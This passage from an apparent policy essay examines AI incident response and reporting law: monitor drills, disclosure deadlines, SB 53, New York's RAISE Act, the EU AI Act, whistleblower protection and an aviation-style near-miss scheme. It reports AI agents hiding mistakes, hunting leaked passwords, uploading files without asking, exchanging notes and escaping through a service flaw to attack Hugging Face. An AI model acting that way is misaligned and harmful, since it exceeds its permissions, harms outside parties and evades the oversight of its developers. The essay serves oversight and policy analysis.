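The monitors have had the most testing. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists methods including recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current activity and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a safeguard. These are sensible ways to test whether a monitor raises an alert. The failure of 27 June came after the alert, however, and testing the response requires a drill. The War Department would have learned a great deal from one in Hawaii in November 1941. For AI, somebody could plant a realistic sign of misbehaviour in a test at three in the morning, without telling the staff on duty, and time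 how long they take to stop it.

### Disclosure and other developers' frameworks

In September OpenAI also adopted deadlines for telling the public about misbehaviour. Any employee can now flag a suspected case for review, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Cases ready for disclosure should become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which will often involve other companies, take longer and have no fixed deadline. The intrusion into Hugging Face would have counted as complex, but OpenAI announced it a day after recognising its own role.

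The first six cases included models that hid mistakes, searched public code for leaked passwords or uploaded files to public websites without asking. The earliest dated from the previous October, so other developers had gone almost a year without hearing about it. An employee who wants an incident disclosed but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders. This is useful, but it would not have helped the two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring, because they had already taken their concerns to senior leaders.

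Other developers' published rules deal mainly with what a model can do. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, uses "early warning" evaluations to detect when a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. These are valuable, but a model can pass one and still misbehave the following week. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 came closer to the committee's principles. In it, Anthropic promised emergency exercises and gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the complaint concerned the official in charge. But an engineer who notices an odd message between two agents may have no reason to think anyone has breached a policy.

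Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from other dangerous industries. They point out that new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account. But a framework shows only what a company has promised, not whether its staff follow it. OpenAI had such a document before the attack. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, covers serious incidents, and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* mentions OpenAI's incident response plan. Yet the message-board sightings that month did not reach the leaders responsible for incidents.

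### What the law requires companies to report

Three laws now deal with incidents at companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act includes rules for such models that have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

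| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| Other deadlines | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under a voluntary code of practice |

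The definitions matter more than the deadlines. California requires a report of a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
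- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone is hurt. It might cover an agent that disguised its activity to escape monitoring. The agents of May 2026 left readable notes in a shared service and reached the internet through a flaw in it. Their actions were unauthorised but not obviously deceptive. For the fourth to apply, OpenAI would also have had to conclude that a catastrophe had become more likely, and nobody who saw the messages seems to have thought so.

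The law was written with catastrophes in mind, and it may not have required disclosure of the July attack, the most serious known attack of its kind. The attack injured nobody, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion. It is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI or only broke through its defences.

The European definition of a "serious incident" also mainly covers harm that has already happened, including death, serious damage to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, with an initial report due within five days. The attack on Hugging Face probably qualifies, but the messages in May do not. The Act also exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and although GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, the research model that did most of the damage was not.

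None of the three laws would have required OpenAI to warn Canadian police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The company decided not to warn them before any of the laws' reporting duties applied, and those duties cover incidents caused by a model, not every dangerous customer.

One provision in California could reveal early signals. Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A conscientious company could include near misses, but only those its staff had recognised. The reporting deadlines have the same limit. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident, so a shorter deadline would not have made OpenAI's staff connect their models with Hugging Face any sooner.

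### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees may recognise a danger before their company does. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with authority over them, about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk or about a violation of the law. The protection applies if they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported, even if they were wrong.

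Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. This is close to the committee's fourth principle. A similar duty to update Short might have required someone at the War Department to read his telegram properly.

The protection is narrow because it depends on an employee's job. A security engineer who monitors dangerous tests would probably qualify, but a researcher who happened to see agents exchanging notes might not, because safety incidents are not part of the researcher's job. The researcher could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and an odd experimental result is rarely illegal. New York's general labour law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe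 is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU extended its whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act in August 2026.

The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring would have had a good case for protection from punishment in California if their jobs covered these risks, but that protection could not have made executives take their advice.

### The price of mandatory reporting

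Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin in September that the industry had no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure. The obvious remedy is a law that requires companies to report early signals as well as harm. The main problem would be the number of reports. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents over a few days in July, and agents often try things that their environment blocks. If each attempt required a report, one series of tests could overwhelm a small state office, and the important report would be as hard to find as the Mori call.

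Reporting requirements might also lead companies to look less carefully. A developer that must report whatever it finds has a reason to monitor less, and its lawyers may advise staff not to write down vague suspicions, which were all that the testers of GPT-4o had.

Aviation has partly solved this problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such near misses. It removes the names, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Accidents must still be investigated.

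AI regulators could divide reports in a similar way, requiring fast reports of harm and serious intrusions and accepting confidential reports of everything smaller. The scheme would need a recipient like NASA, which does not punish pilots or compete with airlines. NASA also employs experienced pilots and air traffic controllers to read the reports, and they can issue an alert when a report describes a hazard that others may face.
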